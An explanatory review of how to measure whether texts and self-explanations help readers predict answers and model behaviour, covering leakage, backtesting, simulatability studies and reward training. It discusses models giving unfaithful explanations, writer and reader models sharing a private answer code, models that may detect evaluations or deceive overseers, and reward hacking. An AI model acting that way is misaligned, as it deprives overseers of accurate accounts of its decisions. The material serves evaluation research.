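Clues in the question or options that give away the answer help readers both with and without the text, so they usually shrink the measured gain from reading it. The sign of such clues is that readers without the text score well above chance on facts they can't know, such as events in an invented town. The tester should first show readers the options alone, then the question and options, both times without the text. If readers beat chance from the options alone, the options need rewriting. If they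 beat chance only after seeing the question, the cause is either its wording or something they already knew.

Open questions avoid the problem with multiple-choice options. Chandak and colleagues had models write their own answers and used another model to compare each with the answer key. On mathematics problems, even a small model's marks had an agreement of 0.97 with those of a rule-based checker, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was only 0.26 for multiple-choice marks.

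### When information comes from after the date of the forecast

To avoid waiting for events, testers often ask for forecasts as of a past date and score them against known outcomes. This is called backtesting, and information from after that date can distort the scores. The gain is too high if the writer has this information, but if the reader has it, the no-text baseline rises and the gain is too low.

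Sometimes the choice of questions reveals the answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine a tester in 2025 using a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the tester can know the answer in 2025 only if it is no. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and 10% in another were trivial for similar reasons. The remedy is to keep a question only if the tester could have confirmed every possible answer by the test date.

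Search is a larger problem. For *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for pages on about 390 resolved forecasting questions, with Google and DuckDuckGo set to return only results from before each question opened. At least one page contained a major clue from after that date for 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one page gave the answer outright for 41% on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

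They found four causes:

- Site owners update old pages. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- Old articles carry new sidebars. One from 2016 linked to news of a missile launch in December 2023.
- Some pages show the wrong date. One that was supposedly last updated in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
- What a page omits can reveal the answer. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran up to 2025 listed no war, which answers whether there was one by 2024.

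El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on 93 questions where at least one page gave the answer. With clean pages, an OpenAI model's forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.242, about the same as with no pages. With pages that contained major clues, the score improved to 0.108. The effect is probably smaller in an ordinary backtest, because these questions had the worst leaks and the model saw the leaky pages without the many clean ones around them.

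Screening catches some leaks. The forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) filters searches by date, uses a model to screen the results, limits the dates its other tools can reach and blocks the sites that publish the outcomes. But the screening model in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) caught 16 leaks and missed 9.

Discarding leaky pages can also make a test too easy. Paleka and colleagues point out that the original version of an updated page may have been misleading, and a forecaster at the time would have had to deal with it.

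El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a frozen, dated copy of the web. But a modern search engine still ranks the old pages using later data. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, pages about the city's virology institute featured prominently. They suggest ranking by simple word counts or with an older model, though the results may be much less relevant.

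### What the model remembers

Cleaning up the search doesn't remove what a model learned in training, which *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls parametric leakage. Asking the model what it knows doesn't guard against this. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on dated facts about the US economy, such as the inflation rate in June 2023. To measure knowledge, they left out figures a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value.

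GPT-5 answered 76% of these questions correctly, against about 27% by chance, but claimed to know only 38% of the facts. It got 61% right on questions about facts it claimed not to know. When the researchers told it to answer as of a past date, the share of outcomes it claimed to know fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed. A tester who trusted those claims would therefore have counted remembered outcomes as forecasts.

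Qian and colleagues recommend measuring a model's accuracy period by period to find its knowledge cutoff. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, although its developer gives a cutoff of December 2023. But a model that can't give monthly prices from 2022 may still correctly name the winner of an election that year, so testers should measure the cutoff with the same kinds of facts that their own questions cover.

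Another common check compares a model's forecasts of events before and after its training cutoff, on the theory that a model that does much better on the earlier events must have memorised them. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, split questions by date for five leading models. Four did significantly better on the earlier questions, even though every question had resolved after the model's cutoff. This is probably because a model's background knowledge is most current just after its training ends.

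They also prove that you can't determine the amount of leakage from forecasts and outcomes alone. Suppose a model's Brier score on past events is 0.12. The model might have scored 0.12 without any leakage, or leakage might have lowered its score from 0.25. The forecasts and outcomes could be the same in either case.

A vague memory of the outcome can distort a score almost as much as a complete one. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked knowledge moves a forecast some fraction w of the way from its leak-free value to the outcome. The squared error is then (1 − w)² times the leak-free error. If the leak-free forecast for an event that happened is 40%, the Brier score is 0.36. Moving halfway to the outcome, to 70%, lowers the score to 0.09. That is 75% of the improvement from knowing the outcome for certain.

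One way to estimate leakage is to compare the model with a second one that can't have seen the outcomes. Li and colleagues report figures that allow a rough estimate. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, had 0.204. On questions that neither could have seen, they scored about 0.23 and 0.21. DeepSeek was better on the earlier questions by 0.094, and GPT-5.1 by only 0.006. The difference of 0.088 is the estimated leakage, and adding it to DeepSeek's score on the earlier questions gives an adjusted score of about 0.224.

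This method assumes that without leakage, both models would have improved by the same amount on the earlier questions. If the second model makes less use of recent background, the method overstates the leakage. The method also depends on knowing when each model's training ended. Li and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3.2 a cutoff around the end of 2024, while Qian and colleagues say it has no publicly stated cutoff.

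Zhang and Stadie applied their methods to frontier models and found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. Five other models looked contaminated in the simple before-and-after comparison but showed no significant leakage at the dates tested.

### When an explanation carries the label

An explanation can help a reader predict a model's answer without giving any reason for it. The simplest way is to state the answer, as in "The answer is True." If explanations for "no" usually contain the word "not", a reader can also learn to look for that word. A writer and a reader that train together could develop a private code, such as starting every rejection with "Overall".

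One sign of a leak is that the reader can predict the answer from the explanation without seeing the question. To check whether the explanation contains more than the answer, the tester can swap explanations between cases with the same answer. For example, if a reader predicts one applicant's rejection just as well from another applicant's explanation, the explanations convey the decision but not the reasons for it. When a model writes the explanations, the tester should also try human readers, who are less likely to pick up a code that signals the answer.

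Deleting the revealing words doesn't solve the problem, because the gaps can be revealing too. In "He ___ ride the horse", the verb form "ride" suggests that the missing word may be "didn't". Researchers have developed two main corrections that don't remove any words from the explanations.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, measure how much explanations help a reader predict a model's output, separately for those that leak the output and those that don't. An explanation counts as leaking if the reader can predict the output from it alone. In each group, they subtract the reader's accuracy with only the input from its accuracy with the input and the explanation. The final score, LAS, is the plain average of the two gains:

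LAS = ½ (gain in the leaking group + gain in the non-leaking group).

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. On those 90, the reader is right 70 times from the input alone and 88 times with the explanation, a gain of 0.20. On the other ten, the reader is right five times from the input alone and four times with the explanation, a gain of −0.10. The overall gain is 0.17, but LAS is (0.20 − 0.10)/2 = 0.05, because the ten non-leaking explanations count for half the score.

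Hase and colleagues used T5, a language model from 2019, as the reader. They tested explanations for common-sense questions and for questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Human explanations had a LAS of 14.7 percentage points on the first set and 4.3 on the second. The best model wrote an explanation for every possible answer before choosing one, and scored 10.3 and 6.7. Another model's non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the reader, so it scored −15.8 on the second set even though the reader predicted 94% of its outputs correctly.

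To check the model reader, three of the researchers made the same predictions for 600 examples. Their judgments of which explanations leaked the answer had a correlation of 0.53 with the model's, but the correlation for the gain on each example was only 0.29. Crowdworkers' ratings of the explanations didn't match LAS well. Crowdworkers gave higher ratings to explanations that gave away the answer, so asking people for ratings doesn't avoid the leakage problem either.

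The main weakness of LAS is that it weights the leaking and non-leaking groups equally. About 97% of the human explanations for the sentence questions leaked, so each non-leaking explanation counted about 32 times as much as a leaking one. If every explanation leaks, LAS is undefined. The grouping is also crude, because a reader who guesses among three answers will be right a third of the time, and LAS will then treat an empty explanation as leaking.

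Hase and colleagues don't consider it a fault in itself when an explanation leaks the answer, since a good reason often implies the answer. In one of their examples, the explanation is that someone who runs too hard is likely to be exhausted, which both answers the question and gives the reason.

### RORA

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, train the reader to disregard the revealing words. Their method has three steps:

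1. A very simple model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. The words that most affect its predictions are marked as likely leaks, since a model this simple can't follow an argument and has to rely on shortcuts.
2. Another model rewrites the marked words to fit each possible answer, so "The answer is True" also appears as "The answer is False".
3. The reader trains on all the versions, always with the original answer as the correct one. A penalty discourages it from using anything that works in one version and fails in another.

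With x for the question, r for the explanation and y for the correct answer, the score is

RORA = average of [log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x)],

where the first probability comes from this reader and the second from one that never sees explanations.

Suppose a reader without an explanation gives the correct answer, "yes", a probability of 60%. An ordinary reader who sees "The answer is True" might move to 99%, a gain of 0.72 bits. After RORA's training, the reader stays at 60% when it sees that sentence, so the gain is zero. If the explanation also gives relevant facts that move the trained reader to 75%, the gain is 0.32 bits.

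One test question was whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human explanation consisted of facts: he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. Jiang and colleagues compared such facts with explanations that leaked the answer, across all the questions.

| Explanation | RORA | Same measure without the correction | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.115 | 0.121 | 0.024 |
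| Facts plus the answer | 0.119 | 0.673 | Undefined |
| Question and answer joined into a statement | 0.043 | 0.505 | 0.131 |
| Answer only | 0.038 | 0.673 | Undefined |

Adding the answer to the facts raised the uncorrected score more than fivefold but barely changed the RORA score. REV, Chen and colleagues' measure that compares a rationale with an empty one, also ranked the bare answer above the facts. RORA ranked explanations written by four models in the same order as human judges did. On single explanations, its correlation with the judges' ratings was 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. The judges were told to reward information beyond the question and answer, which is what RORA is designed to measure.

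RORA takes more work than LAS because the tester has to train several models and choose how strict to be. If the penalty in the third step is too strong, the reader stops using the explanations and every score falls towards zero. The first step can also miss a code that is too subtle for the simple model. And RORA doesn't check whether an explanation is true, so a false but persuasive explanation can score well.

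Another approach changes what the reader has to predict. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) tests whether an explanation helps people predict the model's answers to other inputs, so repeating the original answer is much less useful.

### Checks before trusting a score

Suppose a tester has one model's briefings on 60 towns and four-option questions about each town. The average gain is 0.60 bits, and the tester runs five checks.

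| Check | Result | Expected without leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled texts: each reader gets another town's briefing | 0.02 bits | About zero or below |
| Options without the question | 27% correct | 25% correct |
| A text that only lists likely answers, written from the query | 0.45 bits | Well below 0.60 |
| Paraphrased questions | 0.58 bits | About 0.60 |
| New questions, written after the texts were frozen | 0.35 bits | About 0.60 |

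The first two results are good because they show that the gain depends on having the right town's briefing, and that readers can infer almost nothing about the answers from the options alone. If the gain had been clearly positive with shuffled texts, something common to all the briefings would have been helping readers, such as a general statement that most projects run late.

The third result is a problem because a list of guesses earns three quarters of the full score. Either the queries reveal the questions or the questions cover only obvious facts. The tester should make the queries more general and add questions about less predictable details from the source documents.

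Paraphrasing hardly changed the score, so the result doesn't depend on the exact wording, but this doesn't rule out memorised answers. Zhang and Stadie show that their own paraphrase test can't detect a model that has fully memorised an outcome, because such a model gives the same answer however the question is worded.

The drop to 0.35 bits on new questions could mean that the model had seen the first set, or that the new set is harder. To find out which, the tester can score briefings written by a person who saw neither set. If that person's gain falls from 0.50 to 0.47 bits, difficulty explains only about 0.03 bits of the model's 0.25-bit drop. The tester should then look for the original questions in the model's search logs, and use the new set for the main result.

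## Predicting a model's behaviour from its explanations

In a simulatability test, readers use a model's explanation to predict what the model will do. Researchers use these tests to judge whether explanations reveal how a model decides, which matters to anyone who relies on those explanations to supervise the model.

### Forward and counterfactual prediction

In forward prediction, the reader sees an input and the explanation, and predicts the model's output on that input. The explanation may reveal the output, and leakage-adjusted simulatability corrects for this. In counterfactual prediction, the reader sees the input, the output and the explanation, and predicts the output on a changed input, so an explanation that only repeats the first output doesn't help.

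Suppose a model assesses a 45-year-old man with chest pain, a normal heart trace and normal blood pressure, and answers that he doesn't have heart disease. A reader then has to predict the model's answer for a 65-year-old man who is otherwise identical. The model answers that the older man does have heart disease, so age must have changed the answer. If the model's explanation for its first answer was that heart disease is unlikely before 50, most readers would predict the change. If the explanation cited only the normal heart trace, they would predict the same answer again and be wrong.

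If 40% of readers predict the change without an explanation and 70% predict it with the explanation about age, the gain is 30 percentage points and the normalised gain is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

### Choosing the related inputs

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a test from 7,000 pairs of inputs, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. The datasets cover heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Every question has two possible answers.

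Mayne and colleagues wanted to avoid three faults in earlier tests. Some tests changed only one feature at a time, so they couldn't show whether an explanation captured how features work together. Others inserted random words or let a model edit the input, which produced irrelevant or impossible cases. When the team tried one such method, it produced a patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later.

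Other follow-up questions were too loosely related to the original question. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the reader needs to know what weight it would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include.

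Mayne and colleagues instead paired each record with a neighbour, meaning another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features after numbers such as age were sorted into bands. This keeps the pairs plausible, although the employee records are synthetic and a program generated the moral dilemmas. They also required each record's neighbours to have a mix of true outcomes. When they allowed more features to differ, the normalised gain for one model fell.

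### Results for 18 models

The test covered 18 models, from very small open ones to leading models of late 2025. Five models, including four of the 18, acted as readers. Each reader predicted the second answer once from the two inputs and the first answer, and once with the explanation as well. The table shows results for six of the 18 models, averaged over the readers.

| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with it | Gain (points) | Normalised gain |
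|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 | 36% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28% |

Every model's explanations helped predict its behaviour on average, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and normalised gains of 11% to 37%. Larger Qwen models gave more helpful explanations, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models, and the most helpful explanations came from the small Gemma 3 4B.

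The gain also depends on who is predicting. The two strongest predictors gained about 5 points from explanations, and the other three gained 11 to 12. As a share of the room for improvement, the strong predictors still gained less, at about 24% compared with 33% to 36% for the others. As in the experiments by Poché and colleagues, a capable reader may already predict much of the behaviour by solving the task.

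Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly to find how well a predictor would do if it always knew the model's most likely answer. For Qwen 3 32B, this ideal predictor would have a normalised gain of 78%, while the measured gain was 36%. Randomness therefore explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

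The normalised gain varied widely between subjects. It was 43% on diabetes but only 6% on the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, several models' explanations made predictions worse, and the gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30%.

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car drive on and kill four men, or make it swerve and kill four women. It chose to let the car drive on and explained that it was following the principle of not taking active measures. A reader who believed this explanation would have predicted the same choice when the men and women changed places, but GPT-5.2 chose to make the car swerve and kill the men.

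Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in about 5% to 15% of cases, including 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. For GPT-5.2 the rate was 7.7%, and these cases account for about two fifths of all wrong predictions made after reading its explanations. However, the count includes cases that the predictors would have got wrong anyway. To find out how often the explanation caused the errors, a tester should count only the cases where most predictors were right without it.

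The misleading cases don't suggest that models were hiding prejudice. In the income questions, changing a person's race, sex or age did not make a misleading explanation more likely than usual. In the breast cancer questions, misleading explanations were 1.8 times as likely when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. Individual omissions still occurred, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained one income prediction without mentioning race or marital status, then changed its answer when those two features changed.

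### Explanations written by another model

Any sensible explanation of an answer might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer. They used the three best models from each of the five families.

| Family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation |
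|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Predictors did better with a model's own explanation than with another model's, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, a statistically significant difference in every family. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude listed several factors, including low pay and a junior position. The two models disagreed about a similar employee with more education and longer service. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer about this second employee after reading that model's explanation, but got it wrong after reading the other model's.

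Mayne and colleagues conclude that a model's explanations of its own decisions contain information that an outsider doesn't have. The advantage is small. An outsider's explanation still delivered 88% to 95% of the gain, so much of the benefit doesn't depend on self-knowledge.

Explanations probably produce this shared benefit partly by stopping predictors from overreacting to small differences between cases. When the model's answer stayed the same, predictors without an explanation wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time, compared with 12% to 20% for predictors given the model's own explanation. A tester could check how much this matters by giving predictors no explanation and telling them only how often the model changes its answer between neighbouring cases.

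### When people make the predictions

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) reports a test with 28 university students. The students saw a yes-or-no general knowledge question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. In a second phase they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

The study used 50 starting questions with seven follow-ups each. Language models wrote three of the follow-ups freely. The other four made preset changes to the original question, such as replacing a key word with a related one, turning "some" into "all", adding background facts or adding an "if" clause that removes an assumption.

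Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. If 1 means a 50% guess and 5 means certainty, average confidence rose from 78% to 92%. For a reader with average accuracy who stated the average confidence on every question, the Brier score, a proper score, would worsen from 0.26 to 0.32. Always saying 50% would score 0.25. By this rough estimate, the explanations made predictions worse overall, because the harm from overconfidence outweighed the gain in accuracy.

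Accuracy depended heavily on the type of follow-up question. When the follow-up added background facts, people's accuracy rose from 76% to 82%. When it contained an "if" clause, accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, still worse than guessing. In one "if" example, GPT-4's original answer was that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley, and its explanation was that Oscars have the wrong shape and weight and would be damaged. The follow-up asked whether they could replace the pins if someone modified them to the size, shape and weight of real ones, so readers had to guess whether GPT-4's answer would still be no.

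Students' notes on their reasoning show how explanations helped or misled them. Some students found a rule in the explanation that also answered the follow-up question. Others changed a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a reader wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

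Hong and Roth also used two language models as judges, which appeared to benefit far more than the students. GPT-4.1 gained about 15 points on average, and the weaker GPT-3.5 gained 31. But the models could decline to guess, which the main score counted as a wrong answer, while the students always had to choose.

In one condition, the judge, GPT-4.1, guessed on 77% of the questions without the explanation and 92% with it. Its accuracy when it guessed rose only from 86% to 88%. The score rose from 66% to 81%, mostly because the judge declined less often. If it had flipped a coin whenever it declined, the gain would have been about 7 points instead of 15.

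The model judges were also poor substitutes for the students, agreeing with their yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time. A gain measured with a model judge is therefore weak evidence of what people would learn.

### Comparing kinds of explanation

A model's own account is one kind of explanation. Another is a feature attribution, which a separate program produces by altering parts of the input, measuring how much the output changes, and reporting which parts mattered most. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared the two kinds on 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same encyclopedia passage.

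They explained the answers of three small open models and used GPT-5 mini as the predictor. The table shows the gain in percentage points when a prediction had to match the model's second answer exactly.

| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
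| That sentence plus its most influential word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attributions rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word only | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped most, followed by the quoted influential sentence. The attribution method found useful sentences, since a randomly chosen sentence gained only about 4.5 points for Llama. But when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 mini as the predictor, the gain from the influential sentence fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points, while step-by-step reasoning still gained 17.9.

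The explanations may have helped by supplying facts from the passage. The paper describes a predictor that sees the passage, but the prompts in its appendix contain only the two questions and the model's first answer. If those were the prompts used, the explanation was the predictor's only source of information about the passage.

In one example that fits this reading, the model's reasoning included the observation that the passage mentions only a Western office, never an Office of Eastern Medicine. The follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The predictor guessed 1890 without the reasoning, but when given it, correctly expected the model to say that the question had no answer. Anyone who had read the passage could have pointed out that it never mentions the office.

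The results for the rewritten attributions are consistent with this. For a question about a steam engine patented in 1805, the quoted sentence also gave the date of an earlier invention, which GPT-4o mini left out of its rewrite. Losing such details could explain why the rewrites helped so little. But adding a single word to the quoted sentence, which removes no details, roughly halved the gain for Llama. This suggests that the predictor was also sensitive to wording.

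Hong and Roth also had the predictor use one model's reasoning to predict another model's behaviour. Llama's reasoning produced a gain of 24.0 points for Llama itself and an average of 18.2 for the other two models. Those two models' own reasoning produced a gain of 20.3 points, which is a fairer comparison because it covers the same models. Llama's reasoning therefore gave about 90% of the benefit, close to what Mayne and colleagues found when they swapped explanations. Hong and Roth likewise conclude that most of the gain comes from information about the task, and less from information about the particular model.

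Step-by-step reasoning doesn't always have this advantage. In the January study, it helped the judges no more than justifications written afterwards. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen models' reasoning was less useful than the explanations those models wrote for users, perhaps because the reasoning was over five times as long.

### Does a useful explanation have to be faithful?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its decision. Mayne and colleagues propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, and they measure faithfulness by the normalised gain. But in their January study, Hong and Roth don't claim that the explanations are faithful, because an explanation can improve predictions even if it was made up after the decision.

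Suppose a model rejects loan applicants because of their postcode but explains each rejection by low income. The tester builds 100 pairs from real records, and postcode and income give the same answer in 80 of them. A reader who believes the explanation gets those 80 right. If the same reader would have got 70 right without it, the normalised gain is 10/30, or 33%. An explanation that names the wrong cause can therefore score about as high as GPT-5.2 did.

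Only the 20 pairs where postcode and income disagree can show that the explanation is false. Such pairs are rare in real data when the two features usually go together. The artificial edits that Mayne and colleagues wanted to avoid would separate the features better, so a tester who wants to know what causes the model's behaviour needs some unusual pairs and should report the results on them separately.

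A faithful explanation can also fail to help readers predict a model's behaviour. In one moral dilemma where both outcomes were equally bad, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked an option "arbitrarily". If this was true, the explanation was faithful, but no reader could use it to predict the next choice. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not reward such honesty. A test that asked readers for probabilities could reward it, because a reader who moved from 90% to 50% on an unpredictable choice would avoid a large expected penalty.

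### When behaviour becomes easier to predict

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) show another way the score can fail to reflect what a reader needs. For each of ten types of sensitive request, they asked Llama 3.1 8B to state a rule for what it would refuse and what it would do. They then trained one copy to write rules that matched its behaviour, and another to follow its rules.

As a test of the results, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted, with and without the rule, whether the model would refuse or comply with each of 400 borderline requests. The paper reports the accuracy without the rule and the normalised gain, which together give the accuracy with the rule.

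| Model | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with the rule (implied) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.0% | 70.6% | −0.09 |
| Behaviour trained to match the rules | 78.5% | 72.3% | −0.29 |
| Rules trained to match the behaviour | 73.2% | 94.9% | 0.81 |

Training the behaviour made the model easier to predict with and without the rule. But predictions without the rule improved more, so the normalised gain fell from −0.09 to −0.29. Someone who looked only at that gain would have concluded that the model had become harder to understand. Pres and colleagues suggest vague rules had pushed the model towards generally cautious behaviour, which an outsider would expect anyway. The same training cut the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 15% to 0.5%.

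Training the rules instead raised the normalised gain to 0.81, but some of the new rules had little to do with the requests they were meant to cover. For requests about human control over AI, the trained model wrote a rule that it would not give instructions for hacking credit card systems or describe methods of suicide. The rule did not forbid writing a company policy that gave an AI assistant the final say over which projects to prioritise, and the model complied when a user asked for one.

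A reader can correctly predict that the model will write such a policy without learning why it is willing to. Much of the gain may come from learning that this model complies unless a request is extreme. Giving Gemini that one sentence instead of the rules would show how much more the rules add.

Pres and colleagues also tried a task in which the right explanation was known. They trained the model to produce sequences of flips for 100 named coins, each with a hidden bias, then rewarded it for stating biases that fitted its flips. For ten coins left out of this second stage, the R² between the stated biases and the actual biases in the model's flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than giving every coin the average bias. The stated biases became more accurate as well as more predictive. But a bias describes only the pattern of the flips, not how the model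 produces them.

### What an overseer needs

Pres and colleagues defend prediction as the right goal for auditing. They imagine a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". This policy would be bad, but an accurate statement of it from the model would be useful to an auditor. The auditor would know that the model refuses harmless history questions containing the word and answers dangerous questions that avoid it. The auditor could then decide where the model is safe to use without knowing how it came to behave this way.

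*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness, plausibility and faithfulness as distinct qualities that need separate evaluations. An explanation can be readable and persuasive but misdescribe the model's decision, which gives users unjustified confidence and can hide the model's failures.

Which view is right depends on what the overseer plans to do. An explanation based on income may be good enough for deciding whether to trust the loan model on another ordinary applicant, but not for fixing the model. A lender who corrected how the model handles income would leave the discrimination by postcode in place.

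Better test cases would expose the false explanation, since it predicts badly whenever income and postcode disagree. But testing exposes only differences that show up in the cases tested, so it doesn't protect an overseer against a model that behaves differently when it has an incentive to deceive or detects a test. Mayne and colleagues saw occasional signs that models had detected they were being evaluated, and they leave open whether explanations that are informative in ordinary cases would remain informative if a model had an incentive to deceive.

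## Training models to raise the score

A developer can use a reader-prediction score to train the model that writes the texts. In the simplest method, filtering, a model writes many texts, readers score them, and the developer trains a new model to imitate the best ones. Reinforcement learning uses the score more directly, as a reward for each text the model writes, and adjusts the model to make highly rewarded texts more likely. Training can use the reader's score without subtracting the no-text baseline, because the subtraction doesn't change which text scores highest.

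In either case, training favours whatever raises the score, including the reader's mistakes.

### Linguistic calibration

Band and colleagues rewarded their model based on the reader's forecasts. Ideally, they would have used the results of users' decisions, such as whether a doctor who read the model's clinical note chose the right treatment, but these results are hard to trace back to a text.

A model is linguistically calibrated if the long texts it writes lead a particular reader to calibrated forecasts. In the strictest version, across all the cases where the reader gives three conditions probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, those conditions must turn out to be correct 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The weakest version requires calibration only for the answer the reader considers most likely.

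Even the weakest version of calibration helps with some decisions. Suppose a doctor can treat the most likely condition or order another test, and a wrong treatment counts as a loss of 1 while the test counts as a loss of 0.3. If the doctor's confidence in the top diagnosis is calibrated, treating whenever it exceeds 70% gives a lower average loss than any other threshold. The doctor can also calculate that average loss in advance. Band and colleagues take this guarantee from a 2021 proof by Zhao and colleagues.

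The researchers started with Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, and first trained it to state its confidence. For each of 10,000 queries, they sampled eight answers from the model and had Claude 2.0 merge them into one paragraph, with confidence based on how often each claim appeared. If six answers named one band and two named another, the summary might give them 75% and 25%. They then trained Llama to write such summaries directly. This works to the extent that claims the model repeats across its answers are more likely to be correct.

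The second stage was reinforcement learning, which needs a very cheap reader. Claude made forecasts from texts on 20,000 other queries, and two small models, one for each step of its reading, learned to copy them. Together they form the surrogate reader, which supplies the reward:

reward = log f(y) − λ |1 − sum of f| + C − β log [π(z) / π₀(z)].

f(y) is the probability the surrogate assigns to the true answer after reading text z, and the logarithms are natural. The last term compares the text's likelihood under the model in training, π, with its likelihood under the model from the first stage, π₀. Band and colleagues set λ to 5, C to 5 and β to 0.1.

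The second term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. Suppose a text lists four possible answers and gives each a 90% probability. If one of them is right, the log score alone is −0.11, which is almost perfect. But the probabilities add up to 3.6, so the penalty is 5 × 2.6 = 13. A text that gives each answer 25% scores −1.39 with no penalty.

The last term, averaged over texts, is a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting towards strange texts that the surrogate happens to score highly. A text that has become a thousand times as likely as it was after the first stage receives a penalty of 0.1 × 6.9 = 0.69. Band and colleagues also found that the constant C reduced reward hacking, meaning tricks that raise the reward without improving the text. A constant can't change which text has the highest reward, so this effect presumably comes from how the training algorithm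 works.

The final model was chosen from the five saved versions with the highest surrogate rewards, by taking the one with the lowest calibration error (ECE) when Claude was the reader.

### Results with simulated and human readers

The strongest comparison model of the same size was a Llama model rewarded for texts that contained the correct answer. It rarely expressed doubt, so the simulated reader treated its first answer as 100% certain. Each table cell gives accuracy, then expected calibration error (ECE).

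| Test | Judge | Trained for factual accuracy | Taught from summaries | Then trained on reader forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | People | 59.6%, 0.404 | 57.4%, 0.163 | 60.1%, 0.116 |
| TriviaQA | Claude | 63.3%, 0.367 | 61.0%, 0.166 | 64.7%, 0.108 |
| Jeopardy | Claude | 64.1%, 0.359 | 62.5%, 0.162 | 65.7%, 0.088 |
| SciQ (science exams) | Claude | 56.1%, 0.439 | 54.9%, 0.313 | 56.9%, 0.213 |
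| BioASQ (biomedicine) | Claude | 38.0%, 0.620 | 38.5%, 0.389 | 38.9%, 0.342 |
| Biographies | Fact-check of each claim | 39.9%, 0.601 | 44.5%, 0.301 | 46.8%, 0.266 |

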